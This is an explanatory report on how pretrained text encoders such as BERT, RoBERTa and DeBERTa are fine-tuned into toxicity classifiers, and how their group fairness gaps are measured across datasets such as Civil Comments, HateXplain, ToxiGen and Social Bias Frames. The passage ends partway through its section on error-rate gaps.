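# Bias and group fairness of pretrained text encoders fine-tuned for toxicity classification

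## Pretrained encoders and how they become toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a conversation. Developers often build one from a pretrained text encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and has already been trained on a large body of unlabelled writing. They then train the encoder further on comments that people have marked toxic or non-toxic. The best-known encoder is Google's BERT, from 2018. RoBERTa, XLM-R and several others followed, and their makers published the trained weights, so developers have to choose which encoder to use.

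### The classifier's job and its two errors

Platforms use these classifiers to remove comments, hide them or queue them for human moderators. They do so partly because of the volume of comments and partly because of laws. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, cite the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. They reviewed 140 publications and found no common definition of toxic content. Each dataset uses its own definition, and detection still depends on hand-assigned labels. The annotators of the training data therefore largely determine what a classifier will flag.

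A toxicity classifier can miss abuse, so the insult or threat stays up and the person it targets reads it or leaves. It can also flag harmless speech, which silences someone who broke no rule. In *From BERT to Qwen*, Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025) describe platforms as struggling to curb hate speech without censoring legitimate speech.

A Reddit comment illustrates the second kind of harm: "its always a mistaken identity because they think every black person is a criminal". The writer is complaining about prejudice. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) list the comment among the unbiased texts in their benchmark, which tests how well models detect bias against demographic groups. A classifier that has learned to associate the words "black" and "criminal" with abuse will flag it, and may well silence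 someone the moderation policy is meant to protect. The encoders that Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned wrongly flagged between 20 and 33 percent of the unbiased test texts.

Wrong flags can also depend on how people write. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) fine-tuned BERT on Twitter posts labelled for racism, sexism, hate or offence, then tested a method for reducing racial bias by running the classifiers on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A group gap is a difference in error rate between one such set of texts and a comparison set.

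### What an encoder is and how pretraining works

An encoder works on tokens, the words and word pieces of a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts as a vector that includes information about its position. In the standard ("base") size of BERT, this vector is 768 numbers long and passes through twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of all the other tokens, to its left and right. The weights depend on the tokens themselves. By the last layer, "trash" has a different vector in "take out the trash" than in "you are trash".

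About 110 million adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters, control this process in BERT-base. Pretraining sets them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a fill-in-the-blank exercise. They picked 15 percent of the tokens in each text at random. At 80 percent of the picked positions a special mask token took the word's place, at 10 percent a random token did, and at the last 10 percent the original stayed. The network then had to predict the original token at every picked position. With $\tilde{X}$ for the altered text, $C$ for the picked positions and $x_i$ for the original token at position $i$, pretraining looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

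$$\sum_{i \in C} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{X}).$$

The random and unchanged tokens are included because the mask token never appears in the later task, so a network trained to predict words only at masked positions would face a mismatch there.

Predicting missing words needs no human labels, so the supply of training text is close to unlimited. Filling the gap in "she parked the ___ outside" requires vectors that encode some grammar and some knowledge of what people park. The vectors pick up social regularities in the same way. If an identity word often appears near insults in the pretraining text, a network that predicts well will have learned that association. Researchers call such stereotyped associations pretraining bias, and whether they survive further training has to be tested.

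BERT's pretraining also included next-sentence prediction, in which the network received two segments of text and predicted whether the second followed the first in the source or came from elsewhere. Each case made up half of the examples.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. For a toxicity classifier, the recipe of Devlin and colleagues goes like this:

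1. The encoder's tokeniser cuts the comment into tokens and puts a special classification token in front. BERT's tokeniser, called WordPiece, has about 30,000 entries and splits words that it lacks. Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, give the example of "learning", which becomes "learn" and "ing". A misspelt insult can break into several pieces that mean little on their own.
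2. The tokens pass through all the layers. Out comes one vector per token, and the classifier keeps the vector of the classification token, $C$, as a summary of the whole comment.
3. $C$ goes into a classification head, a small new layer whose weights $W$ start at random. The head produces one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$.
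4. A loss function compares the probabilities with the human label $y$: $L = -\log p_y$. Suppose the head gives "non-toxic" a score of 0.2 and "toxic" a score of 1.4. The probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77. If the annotators marked the comment toxic, the loss is 0.26; if they marked it non-toxic, it is 1.46.
5. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each weight, and an optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In its plainest form the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

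Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in batches of 32 examples, made three passes through the training data, and chose the learning rate from four values between 0.00002 and 0.00005. A finished toxicity classifier flags a comment when the probability it assigns to the toxic class exceeds a decision threshold.

With two labels, the head has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, against 110 million in the encoder. Nearly everything the classifier can do therefore starts from pretraining, so we might expect the choice of encoder to matter. However, step 5 updates the encoder's weights as well as the head's, and training on enough labelled comments could remove much of the difference between two encoders. Devlin and colleagues note that $C$ is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning.

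Hardly anyone trains an encoder from scratch, because fine-tuning a pretrained one takes far less compute. Any result in the BERT paper takes at most a few hours of fine-tuning on one graphics processor (GPU). Pretraining RoBERTa took a day on 1,024 GPUs, according to *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019).

### The encoders and what distinguishes them

BERT's pretraining text was a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), about 16 gigabytes in all. Most of it is edited prose, which is very different from online comments. BERT comes in a base size and a large size, which has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

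Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture in *RoBERTa* but changed how they trained it. They used 160 gigabytes of text, adding news, stories and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also used much larger batches and chose a new random mask each time a text was repeated. Their tokeniser builds its 50,000 entries from bytes, so it can represent any string. The larger vocabulary adds about 15 million parameters to the base model.

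Liu and colleagues also dropped next-sentence prediction, though some secondary tables wrongly list it among RoBERTa's objectives. The table in *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) correctly lists only masked words. Devlin and colleagues had reported that removing next-sentence prediction hurt performance, so Liu and colleagues retrained BERT-base with and without it and took medians over five random seeds. When they removed it and trained on continuous text from single documents, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 84.7 percent on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows logically from another, and from 64.2 to 65.6 percent on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. Accuracy fell from 92.9 to 92.7 percent on SST-2, which asks whether a single sentence is positive or negative and is the closest of the three to toxicity classification.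 Liu and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment removed the next-sentence loss but kept the paired input.

*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reduced BERT's base model from 108 million parameters to 12 million by using one set of layer weights in every layer and shortening the vocabulary vectors from 768 numbers to 128. It was trained on the same text as BERT and also has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. The changes mainly save memory, since ALBERT-large has 18 times fewer parameters than BERT-large but trains only 1.7 times faster. ALBERT also replaced next-sentence prediction with a task in which the network sees two consecutive segments, sometimes swapped, and predicts whether they are in the right order. Lan and colleagues argued that a network could solve next-sentence prediction just by noticing a change of topic.

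DistilBERT, by Sanh and colleagues, has 66 million parameters in six layers, which they initialised by copying every other layer of BERT. They trained it on the same text as BERT, mainly to match BERT's predicted probabilities for masked words, and left out next-sentence prediction. It runs 60 percent faster than BERT and keeps 97 percent of its score on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Because DistilBERT learned from BERT's predictions, it may well have picked up some of BERT's stereotyped associations too.

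In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) replaced the masked-word prediction objective. A small helper network fills the masked positions with plausible words, and the main network classifies every token as original or substitute. The main network therefore learns from all the tokens instead of only the masked 15 percent. After pretraining, Clark and colleagues discarded the helper and fine-tuned only the main network. The base version matches BERT in size and pretraining text, while the large version used ten times as much text, 33 billion tokens.

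The change in DeBERTa is to self-attention. BERT adds a token's position to its content at the start, in a single vector. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, gave each token a content vector $H$ and separate vectors $P$ for its position relative to other tokens. Leaving out some learned projections, the attention between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$A_{i,j} = H_i H_j^\top + H_i P_{j|i}^\top + P_{i|j} H_j^\top,$$

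so it depends on what the two words are and on how far apart they stand. "Deep" and "learning", in their example, belong together much more closely side by side than in different sentences. Absolute positions enter only at the end, just before the network predicts the masked words. He and colleagues pretrained the base and large models on 78 gigabytes with a vocabulary like RoBERTa's. They also trained a separate, much bigger model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, to which those two figures do not apply. Later versions carry the same name (Majumdar and colleagues used version 2 and version 3), so a result for "DeBERTa" means little without the version number.

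HateBERT and BERTweet both use BERT's architecture but are trained on social media text. Caselli and colleagues made HateBERT by continuing to train BERT on Reddit posts from communities banned for hateful or offensive language, as *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) describes. In *BERTweet*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained a model the size of BERT-base from scratch, using RoBERTa's procedure on 850 million English tweets (80 gigabytes) and a 64,000-entry vocabulary built from those tweets. They replaced user names and links with placeholders and emoji with words, so anyone who fine-tunes BERTweet should prepare comments in the same way.

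A multilingual encoder learns many languages at once. mBERT applies BERT's recipe to Wikipedia in about a hundred languages, but Wikipedia has very little text in the smaller ones. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) built XLM-R to get past this limit, in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained it on more than two terabytes of filtered web pages in 100 languages, with predicting masked words as the only objective and a single tokeniser of 250,000 entries that works on raw text in every language. XLM-R has 270 million parameters in its base version and 550 million in its large one. The base figure is slightly misleading because 192 million of those parameters (250,000 × 768) are vocabulary vectors. The layers above them have the same dimensions as BERT-base's but handle a hundred languages instead of one.

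Warner and colleagues introduced ModernBERT in 2024. Freeman and colleagues describe a vocabulary of 50,368 entries and attention that alternates between a token's neighbourhood and the whole text. This attention pattern lets the model take inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. Few comments are that long, so the higher limit matters mainly to a moderator who wants to include the surrounding thread.

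### Why small encoders survive beside generative models

Large generative models, such as those behind chatbots, can classify text without fine-tuning if a moderator writes the rules into a prompt. Majumdar and colleagues compared this approach with fine-tuned encoders on detecting biased text. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-base reached an F1 score (which combines the share of biased texts caught with the share of flags that were right) of 90.8 out of 100 and took 13 milliseconds per text. Llama-3.1-70B, a generative model more than 500 times larger, reached 88.8 with ten examples in its prompt and took 591 milliseconds. It also wrongly flagged 56 percent of the unbiased texts, compared with 30 percent for RoBERTa. Stronger generative models have come out since, so RoBERTa's lead in accuracy may be gone, but the difference in computation comes from model size and is harder to close.

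*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler et al., 2026) reports less favorable results for encoders, on chatbot answers instead of user comments. A fine-tuned encoder from the ModernBERT family, with 150 million parameters, scored an F1 of 0.547, compared with 0.385 for LlamaGuard-4, a generative model built for safety filtering, and 0.767 for the best prompted judge. These scores are rough because the reference labels were for the prompts, not the answers. The encoder processed 187 times as many texts per second as LlamaGuard-4. Jeon and colleagues recommend using encoders as a first filter that passes hard cases to a larger model.

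The advantage may come more from fine-tuning and small size than from the encoder design. Mon Gomis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5, a generative model with half a billion parameters, on a single English hate speech dataset. It scored slightly higher than DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which both scored above 0.80. But on the twelve datasets Majumdar and colleagues used, fine-tuned GPT-2 models, which are also generative, scored lower than encoders of similar or smaller size.

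### Changing only the encoder

Someone who has decided to use an encoder needs to know how the choice of encoder affects performance and group gaps. This can be tested by changing only the encoder and keeping the labelled data, head, training procedure and threshold rule the same. Even then, the swap can change several things at once. Replacing BERT with HateBERT changes little besides the pretraining text, but replacing BERT with RoBERTa changes the text, tokeniser, objective, masking and batch size, so a difference between the resulting classifiers cannot be attributed to any one of these. The results are also specific to the dataset. A group gap comes from a trained model's errors on particular texts with particular labels, so the same encoder may show a wide gap on one collection of comments and a narrow one on another.

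## Choosing the dataset and defining the groups

Computing a group gap requires texts with two labels, one for whether the text is toxic and one for whether it belongs to the group. The false positive rate for comments about Muslims is the share of non-toxic comments about Muslims that the classifier flags, so the data must include such comments. The true positive rate requires toxic comments about Muslims. The comparison set also needs both toxic and non-toxic texts. That makes four categories, and some well-known toxicity datasets have almost no texts in one of them.

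### Three ways to put a comment in a group

Suppose a Black man posts "My Muslim neighbors be cooking all night and I ain't even mad". Researchers who group texts by the identity they mention will count this comment under Muslims. Those who group by author will count it under Black men, and those who group by dialect will count it under African-American English, because "be" marks a habit. If a classifier wrongly flags the comment as toxic, the error raises a different group's false positive rate in each analysis, so two audits of the same classifier can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

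The classifier's only input is the text, so a gap between Black and white authors has to come from something in the writing, such as topic or dialect, or from how annotators labelled it.

Researchers often group texts by the social groups they mention, largely because the data rarely allow anything else. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned more than a dozen pretrained models on two toxicity datasets and grouped the texts by content because they had no information on who wrote them. Some researchers instead estimate the author's attributes, as in the Multilingual Twitter Corpus. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, asked annotators to guess whether the writer of an offensive post belonged to the group it targets. The annotators said yes in 4.6 percent of cases, but their agreement on this question was low, with a Krippendorff's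 alpha of 0.17 (0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement). Sap and colleagues also used software to guess each post's dialect from its words. It classed 78 percent of the posts as White-aligned English and fewer than 10 percent as showing signs of African-American English.

A comment may count as mentioning an identity because it contains a keyword or because a human reader judges that it does. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) built one of their groups by searching for "african", "african american" and "black". Keyword search costs almost nothing, but it also matches phrases such as "black coffee" and misses comments that describe a group without naming it. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) paid people to read the comments and tick the identities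 they found, which caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage".

### Four datasets

Borkan and colleagues' collection is called Civil Comments, or the Jigsaw "Unintended Bias" data, after the Google unit that released it for a competition in 2019. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses posts from Twitter and from Gab, a similar network where white supremacists gather. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) uses texts written by the generative model GPT-3. Sap and colleagues' collection of posts is formally the Social Bias Inference Corpus, though many people call it Social Bias Frames.

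| Dataset | Texts | Source | Share toxic | Toxicity label | Group label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1,804,875 | comments on news articles | 8% | crowd raters | identities mentioned, for about 450,000 comments |
| HateXplain | 20,148 | Twitter, Gab | 59%, counting hateful and offensive posts | majority of three annotators | ten target communities |
| ToxiGen | 274,186 | GPT-3 | 50% | the prompt behind the text | 13 minority groups, also from the prompt |
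| Social Bias Frames | 44,671 | Reddit, Twitter, hate sites | 45% | three annotators | targeted group, in free text |

**Civil Comments** is the only one of the four datasets in which toxic comments are as rare as a moderator might expect. Raters judged toxicity as speech that drives people out of a conversation, choosing among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Baldini and colleagues counted a comment as toxic when the score from these ratings was above 0.5. For the identity labels, raters answered questions such as which genders a comment refers to. Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of those comments so that raters would see identity content often.

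About three quarters of the comments have no identity label at all. A comparison set of comments "without religion" will therefore contain some that do mention religion. Baldini and colleagues point out that one can compare the group with all texts instead, because the overall rate needs no identity labels. This changes the size of the gap a little. Write $r_g$ for the group's true positive rate, $r_c$ for everyone else's, and $p$ for the group's share of the toxic texts. The overall rate is $r = p\,r_g + (1-p)\,r_c$, so

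$$r_g - r = (1-p)(r_g - r_c).$$

When a group makes up a few percent of the data, its gap against all texts is nearly equal to its gap against the rest. In HateXplain, where more than a third of the test posts concern race, the gap against all texts could be a third smaller than the gap against the rest. The group's own rate is still calculated from labeled comments, which preselection may have made unusual.

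**HateXplain** consists of posts from Gab and Twitter that Mathew and colleagues found by searching for words from lists used in earlier hate speech research, so even the harmless posts tend to contain charged vocabulary. Three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and all three disagreed on 919 posts. Of the rest, 80 percent of the Gab posts were judged hateful or offensive, against 34 percent of the tweets, so a classifier could do fairly well by learning to recognise Gab posts. For the group label, at least two of the three annotators had to pick the same target, and Mathew and colleagues kept the communities with at least 100 posts: African, Islam, Jewish, Gay, Women, Refugee, Arab, Caucasian, Hispanic and Asian.

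A two-way label requires merging classes, and Baldini and colleagues counted both hateful and offensive posts as toxic. Mathew and colleagues had separated the two partly because some slurs and swearwords appear in the ordinary speech of African-American users and in rap lyrics. Merging the classes gives a reclaimed slur that an annotator marked "offensive" the same label as a call for violence.

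**ToxiGen** was designed to include both benign and toxic statements about every group it covers. Hartvigsen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with neutral or hostile example sentences about a group and collected its continuations, yielding roughly 10,000 benign and 10,000 toxic statements for each of 13 groups. About 98 percent contain no slurs or profanity, which makes the toxic ones hard to detect. However, each label records only which kind of prompt produced the statement. When human annotators rated the output of 125 prompts, they agreed with 95 percent of the "benign" labels but only 68 percent of the "toxic" ones. Agreement with the "toxic" labels was 40 percent when the team ran the same prompts while steering GPT-3 against an existing classifier. The dataset contains 14,174 statements generated with such steering. A classifier that correctly passes a harmless statement labeled "toxic"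 will appear to have missed abuse.

ToxiGen's subset of 792 human-rated statements is the better test set, but it has only about 60 statements per group, of which fewer than 20 are toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately left out white, heterosexual and able-bodied people to cover the targets of oppression, so ToxiGen cannot show whether a classifier treats comments about Black people differently from comments about white people. Groups also cannot be defined by author, because a machine generated all the statements.

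**Social Bias Frames** has the most detailed annotation, but it doesn't directly support computing a false positive rate by group. Annotators said whether a post could be "offensive to anyone", and only those who answered yes or maybe went on to name the targeted group, from a starter list or in their own words, which produced 1,414 distinct groups. A post that all three annotators found harmless therefore has no group label, even if it plainly talks about women or Jews. Group labels have to be added to these posts first, usually with keywords.

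The definition of the toxicity label matters as much as the group label. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) compared the written definitions behind six hate speech datasets. By their reading, two definitions exclude dominant groups as targets, so "white men are trash" would not count as hate speech. Two others include dominant groups (HateXplain is one), and two leave the matter open. A classifier may not follow its dataset's definition, however. They fine-tuned two encoders on each dataset, five times each, and tested them on simple examples of each kind of hate. Classifiers trained on the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus missed much of the hate against dominant groups, even though its definition explicitly covers them.

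### Coarse groups and fine groups

Baldini and colleagues mostly used three broad groups: texts that mention any religion, any race, or any gender or sexual orientation. They chose these partly because most of the finer groups make up far less than 1 percent of the data, and partly because the finer groups overlap. In their Civil Comments test set, 40 percent of the comments that mention men also mention women.

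The small counts make group error rates hard to estimate. That test set has 97,320 comments, of which 3,316 mention religion and 1,911 mention race. If a fifth of the comments are toxic in a fine group of 100, the smallest that Baldini and colleagues analysed, the true positive rate is estimated from 20 comments, and one more miss lowers it by five percentage points. If the true rate is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 from sampling alone.

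Broad groups can hide differences between the smaller groups they contain. For a fine-tuned BERT, Baldini and colleagues measured the equalized odds gap, which is the larger of the absolute gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. It was 0.18 for religion as a whole, 0.20 for comments about Muslims, 0.10 for comments about Christians, and 0.06 for comments about Jews. The overall figure doesn't show that the problem was mainly with comments about Muslims, though the counts are small enough that the exact order of the three is somewhat uncertain.

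The gaps were 0.13 for comments about men and 0.12 for comments about women. Baldini and colleagues took the similarity as support for broad groups, reasoning that classifiers struggle with comments about gender in general. The overlap between the groups weakens that argument. If two fifths of the comments about men are also about women, many of the same errors count toward both gaps, which would be close anyway.

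A reasonable practice is to report the broad groups, add every fine group with enough toxic and non-toxic texts to estimate the error rate on each, and list the counts beside the gaps. HateXplain is easier in one respect because 468 of its 1,924 test posts concern religion, a far larger share than in Civil Comments, though a much smaller number.

### How the data produce a gap whatever the encoder

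The classic case is a classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments and 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of the comments in their test sample from the same source were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives

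$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58.$$

More than half of the comments containing the word "gay" were toxic. The share was about 38 percent for "homosexual", 11 percent for "black" and 9 percent for "atheist". A classifier that treats "gay" as evidence of toxicity accurately reflects its training data, and any encoder fine-tuned on those comments will be trained on the same proportions.

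Dixon and colleagues then tested whether the imbalance was the cause. They trained one classifier on the original comments, another with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to bring the toxic share for each identity term back to normal, and a third with 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times. On artificial sentences such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___", filled with 50 identity terms, the chosen passages cut the spread in false positive rates between terms by 29 percent, while the random passages left it 5 percent wider. AUC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one, stayed at 0.96 on ordinary comments for all three versions, so overall performance alone would not have revealed the difference. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design than BERT, so the experiment doesn't show how far pretraining would reduce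 or worsen the effect.

Borkan and colleagues later compared an early version of Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier with a newer one built with this method. The newer version did better on short comments, where Dixon's team had found the worst imbalance, but changed little over comments of all lengths. Results did not improve for groups such as Black and Asian people, for whom the developers had added no harmless texts. Both results fit the view that the training data caused the gap.

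Collecting a new set of real comments does not remove the skew. In Civil Comments, 28 percent of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 14 percent of those that mention women and 8 percent overall. The imbalance is stronger in Social Bias Frames, where over 93 percent of mentions of Jewish people are toxic, according to Hartvigsen and colleagues. People attack these groups online, and researchers who collect hate speech from hate sites will find few non-toxic mentions of them there.

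### Biased labels

Bias can also enter through the annotators. Classifiers trained on several widely used Twitter datasets label tweets in African-American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, and the human labels are also correlated with dialect. Annotators mark fewer of these tweets offensive when the task draws their attention to the dialect, which suggests that many of the original labels came from misreading. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. This kind of comparison measures how often each group's tweets are flagged, but measuring error rates also requires reliable labels for the test tweets.

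Borkan and colleagues state that their metrics assume reliable labels, a condition that is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 20 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English as toxic. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will wrongly flag those 20 tweets, yet its measured false positive rate is zero and its true positive rate is 100 percent. If it does as well on other tweets, the measured gap between groups is also zero. A group gap can therefore reveal identity-term imbalance but completely miss a label bias that the test set shares with the training set.

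It matters who the annotators are. In Social Bias Frames, 82 percent were White and 4 percent each were Black, Asian and Hispanic. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual labels, with each annotator's gender and ethnicity, to examine whose judgement a classifier reproduces. It tests eight fine-tuned classifiers and three generative models on Social Bias Frames and on CREHate, a set of 1,580 posts with about 27 labels each. The groups are groups of annotators (white men, white women, non-white men, non-white women), and the texts are the same for every group.

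For each label they computed a Brier score, the mean squared distance between the classifier's probabilities $p(y)$ and the label, written as 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others:

$$b = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \left(o_y - p(y)\right)^2.$$

Urbinati and colleagues scored the classifier against each annotator's labels and against the majority labels, then subtracted the majority score from the annotator score. The difference shows whether the classifier agrees more with that annotator or with the majority. They then measured how far each group's pattern of differences was from the pattern for all annotators.

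F1 scores looked similar across groups, and the models predicted women's labels better in 15 of 22 comparisons. The uncertainty measure looked worse for some groups. On Social Bias Frames, HateBERT's score was 0.00005 for white men, 0.0034 for non-white men and 0.0045 for non-white women, where higher means further from the whole. Urbinati and colleagues conclude that classifiers have a bias against non-white people that F1 does not reveal.

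The evidence for that is mixed. White annotators supplied most of the labels in Social Bias Frames, so they largely determine the pattern for all annotators, and a white group will be close to it almost automatically. On CREHate, whose annotators have a very different make-up, non-white men had the lowest score of the four groups for ten of the eleven models. Non-white women fared worst for most models there, so part of the finding still holds. The eight classifiers differ in both training data and encoder, and the audit can't separate the effects of the two. It is better evidence that the choice of annotators changes the result than that any one encoder is unfair.

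### A property of the model and the dataset together

Written out, the gap in false positive rate for a classifier $f$, a dataset $D$ and a group $g$ is

$$\Delta(f, D, g) = P_D(f \text{ flags} \mid \text{non-toxic}, g) - P_D(f \text{ flags} \mid \text{non-toxic}, \text{not } g).$$

Everything inside $P$ depends on $D$, that is, on which texts someone collected, who labelled them and how they assigned the groups. Even if the classifier stays fixed, $\Delta$ can change when human-labelled groups replace keyword groups. Researchers call a judgement based on such numbers dataset-level fairness. A statement like "RoBERTa is fairer than BERT" is incomplete without the dataset and the group definition, and whether it holds on new data needs a separate test.

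A small $\Delta$ also doesn't show how the classifier treats a particular text. A classifier could flag a harmless comment about a Muslim wedding but pass the same comment about a Christian one, and do the reverse for comments about schools. The two groups would have equal error rates, even though the identity word alone decided the outcome in each pair. Individual fairness requires that similar texts get similar treatment, and testers check it by swapping identity words in a fixed sentence. Ashktorab and colleagues had 24 machine learning practitioners choose among three toxicity classifiers after seeing overall accuracy, then group results, then swapped sentences. The kind of metric shown affected which classifier they considered fair.

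A gap between groups also doesn't show how the classifier reached its decisions. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a RoBERTa classifier whose developer had trained it on Civil Comments to reduce group differences. They filled the sentence "They are ___" with adjectives from very negative to very positive and averaged the resulting vectors for each level to get a direction. They then checked how often moving a random tweet's vector slightly in that direction raised its toxicity score. Very negative adjectives raised it for 87 percent of tweets, while neutral and positive ones raised it for none. When they replaced "They" with an identity term, the classifier became sensitive to neutral adjectives for some kinds of toxicity, and for some groups it could also become sensitive to positive ones.

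The harm depends on what a platform does with the scores. Dixon and colleagues distinguish "unintended bias" in a model from unfairness in how it is used. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, a classifier that scores comments too high for containing the word "gay" makes it hard to discuss gay people there. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones as they go, the same bias gets comments about gay people online sooner and delays other comments. If the moderators publish everything they approve in one batch, the bias may not harm the writers.

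## Measuring performance and group gaps

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two encoders, A and B, on the same labelled comments, then runs both classifiers on 10,000 new comments, 1,000 of which mention religion.

| Comments | Number | Flagged with encoder A | Flagged with encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mention religion | 200 | 150 | 170 |
| Harmless, mention religion | 800 | 80 | 160 |
| Toxic, other | 1,000 | 800 | 780 |
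| Harmless, other | 8,000 | 400 | 320 |

Classifiers A and B each catch 950 of the 1,200 toxic comments and wrongly flag 480 of the 8,800 harmless ones. Any performance measure calculated from those totals is the same for both, although B wrongly flags twice as many comments about religion as A does. The developer can see this difference only by calculating error rates for each group.

### Overall performance

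The totals contain 950 true positives (TP, toxic and flagged), 480 false positives (FP, harmless but flagged), 250 false negatives (FN, toxic but missed) and 8,320 true negatives (TN, harmless and left alone). Precision $P$ is the share of flags that are right. Recall $R$ is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, so it is another name for the true positive rate. The F1 score of the toxic class is the harmonic mean of the two:

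$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = 0.664, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = 0.792, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = 0.722.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If 1,200 of 10,000 comments were toxic, a classifier that flagged every comment would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.12 and its F1 0.21.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 0.927 for both encoders, but a program that never flags anything scores 0.88 on the same comments. On Civil Comments, where 8 percent of the texts are toxic, Baldini and colleagues put the accuracy of such a program at about 92 percent. Every model they fine-tuned on that dataset reached roughly 95 percent, only about three points higher.

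Three other measures average over the two classes. With $F_1^{non}$ for the F1 score of the non-toxic class (0.958 here) and $\pi$ for the toxic share of the test set, they are

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right),$$

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1 + F_1^{non}\right), \qquad \text{weighted } F_1 = \pi F_1 + (1-\pi) F_1^{non}.$$

| Measure | Encoders A and B | A program that never flags |
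|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.930 | 0.824 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.869 | 0.500 |
| Macro F1 | 0.840 | 0.468 |
| F1 of the toxic class | 0.722 | 0 |

Weighted F1 has nearly the same weakness as accuracy because most of the weight goes to the non-toxic class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) argues that there may be little reason to prefer it to accuracy. If a paper reports "an F1 of 0.93" on Civil Comments without further detail, that may well be weighted F1, and the same classifier's toxic-class F1 could be 0.72.

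Macro F1 in this report is the mean of the class F1 scores, but some researchers use the harmonic mean of precision averaged over the classes and recall averaged over the classes. For encoders A and B, the second formula gives 0.842 instead of 0.840, which hardly matters. The gap is much larger for a classifier that sees 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic, and flags only one, correctly. Its mean class F1 is 0.49, while the second formula gives 0.66. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found that the second formula can give misleadingly high scores to such lopsided classifiers and can even change which of two classifiers ranks higher. It recommends the mean of the class F1 scores.

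F1 also depends on how much of the test set is toxic. If encoder A kept its true positive rate of 0.79 and its false positive rate of 0.055 on a test set that was half toxic, its precision would rise from 0.66 to 0.94 and its toxic-class F1 from 0.72 to 0.86. Researchers often balance their test data this way. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) did so in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services on Civil Comments, HateXplain, ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames. F1 scores from the balanced and original versions of a dataset therefore can't be compared directly.

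### Gaps in error rates

Write $g$ for the group, here comments that mention religion, and $c$ for the comparison set. The two gaps are

$$\Delta_{TPR} = TPR_g - TPR_c, \qquad \Delta_{FPR} = FPR_g - FPR_c,$$

and the equalized odds gap combines them, either as the larger of the two or as their average:

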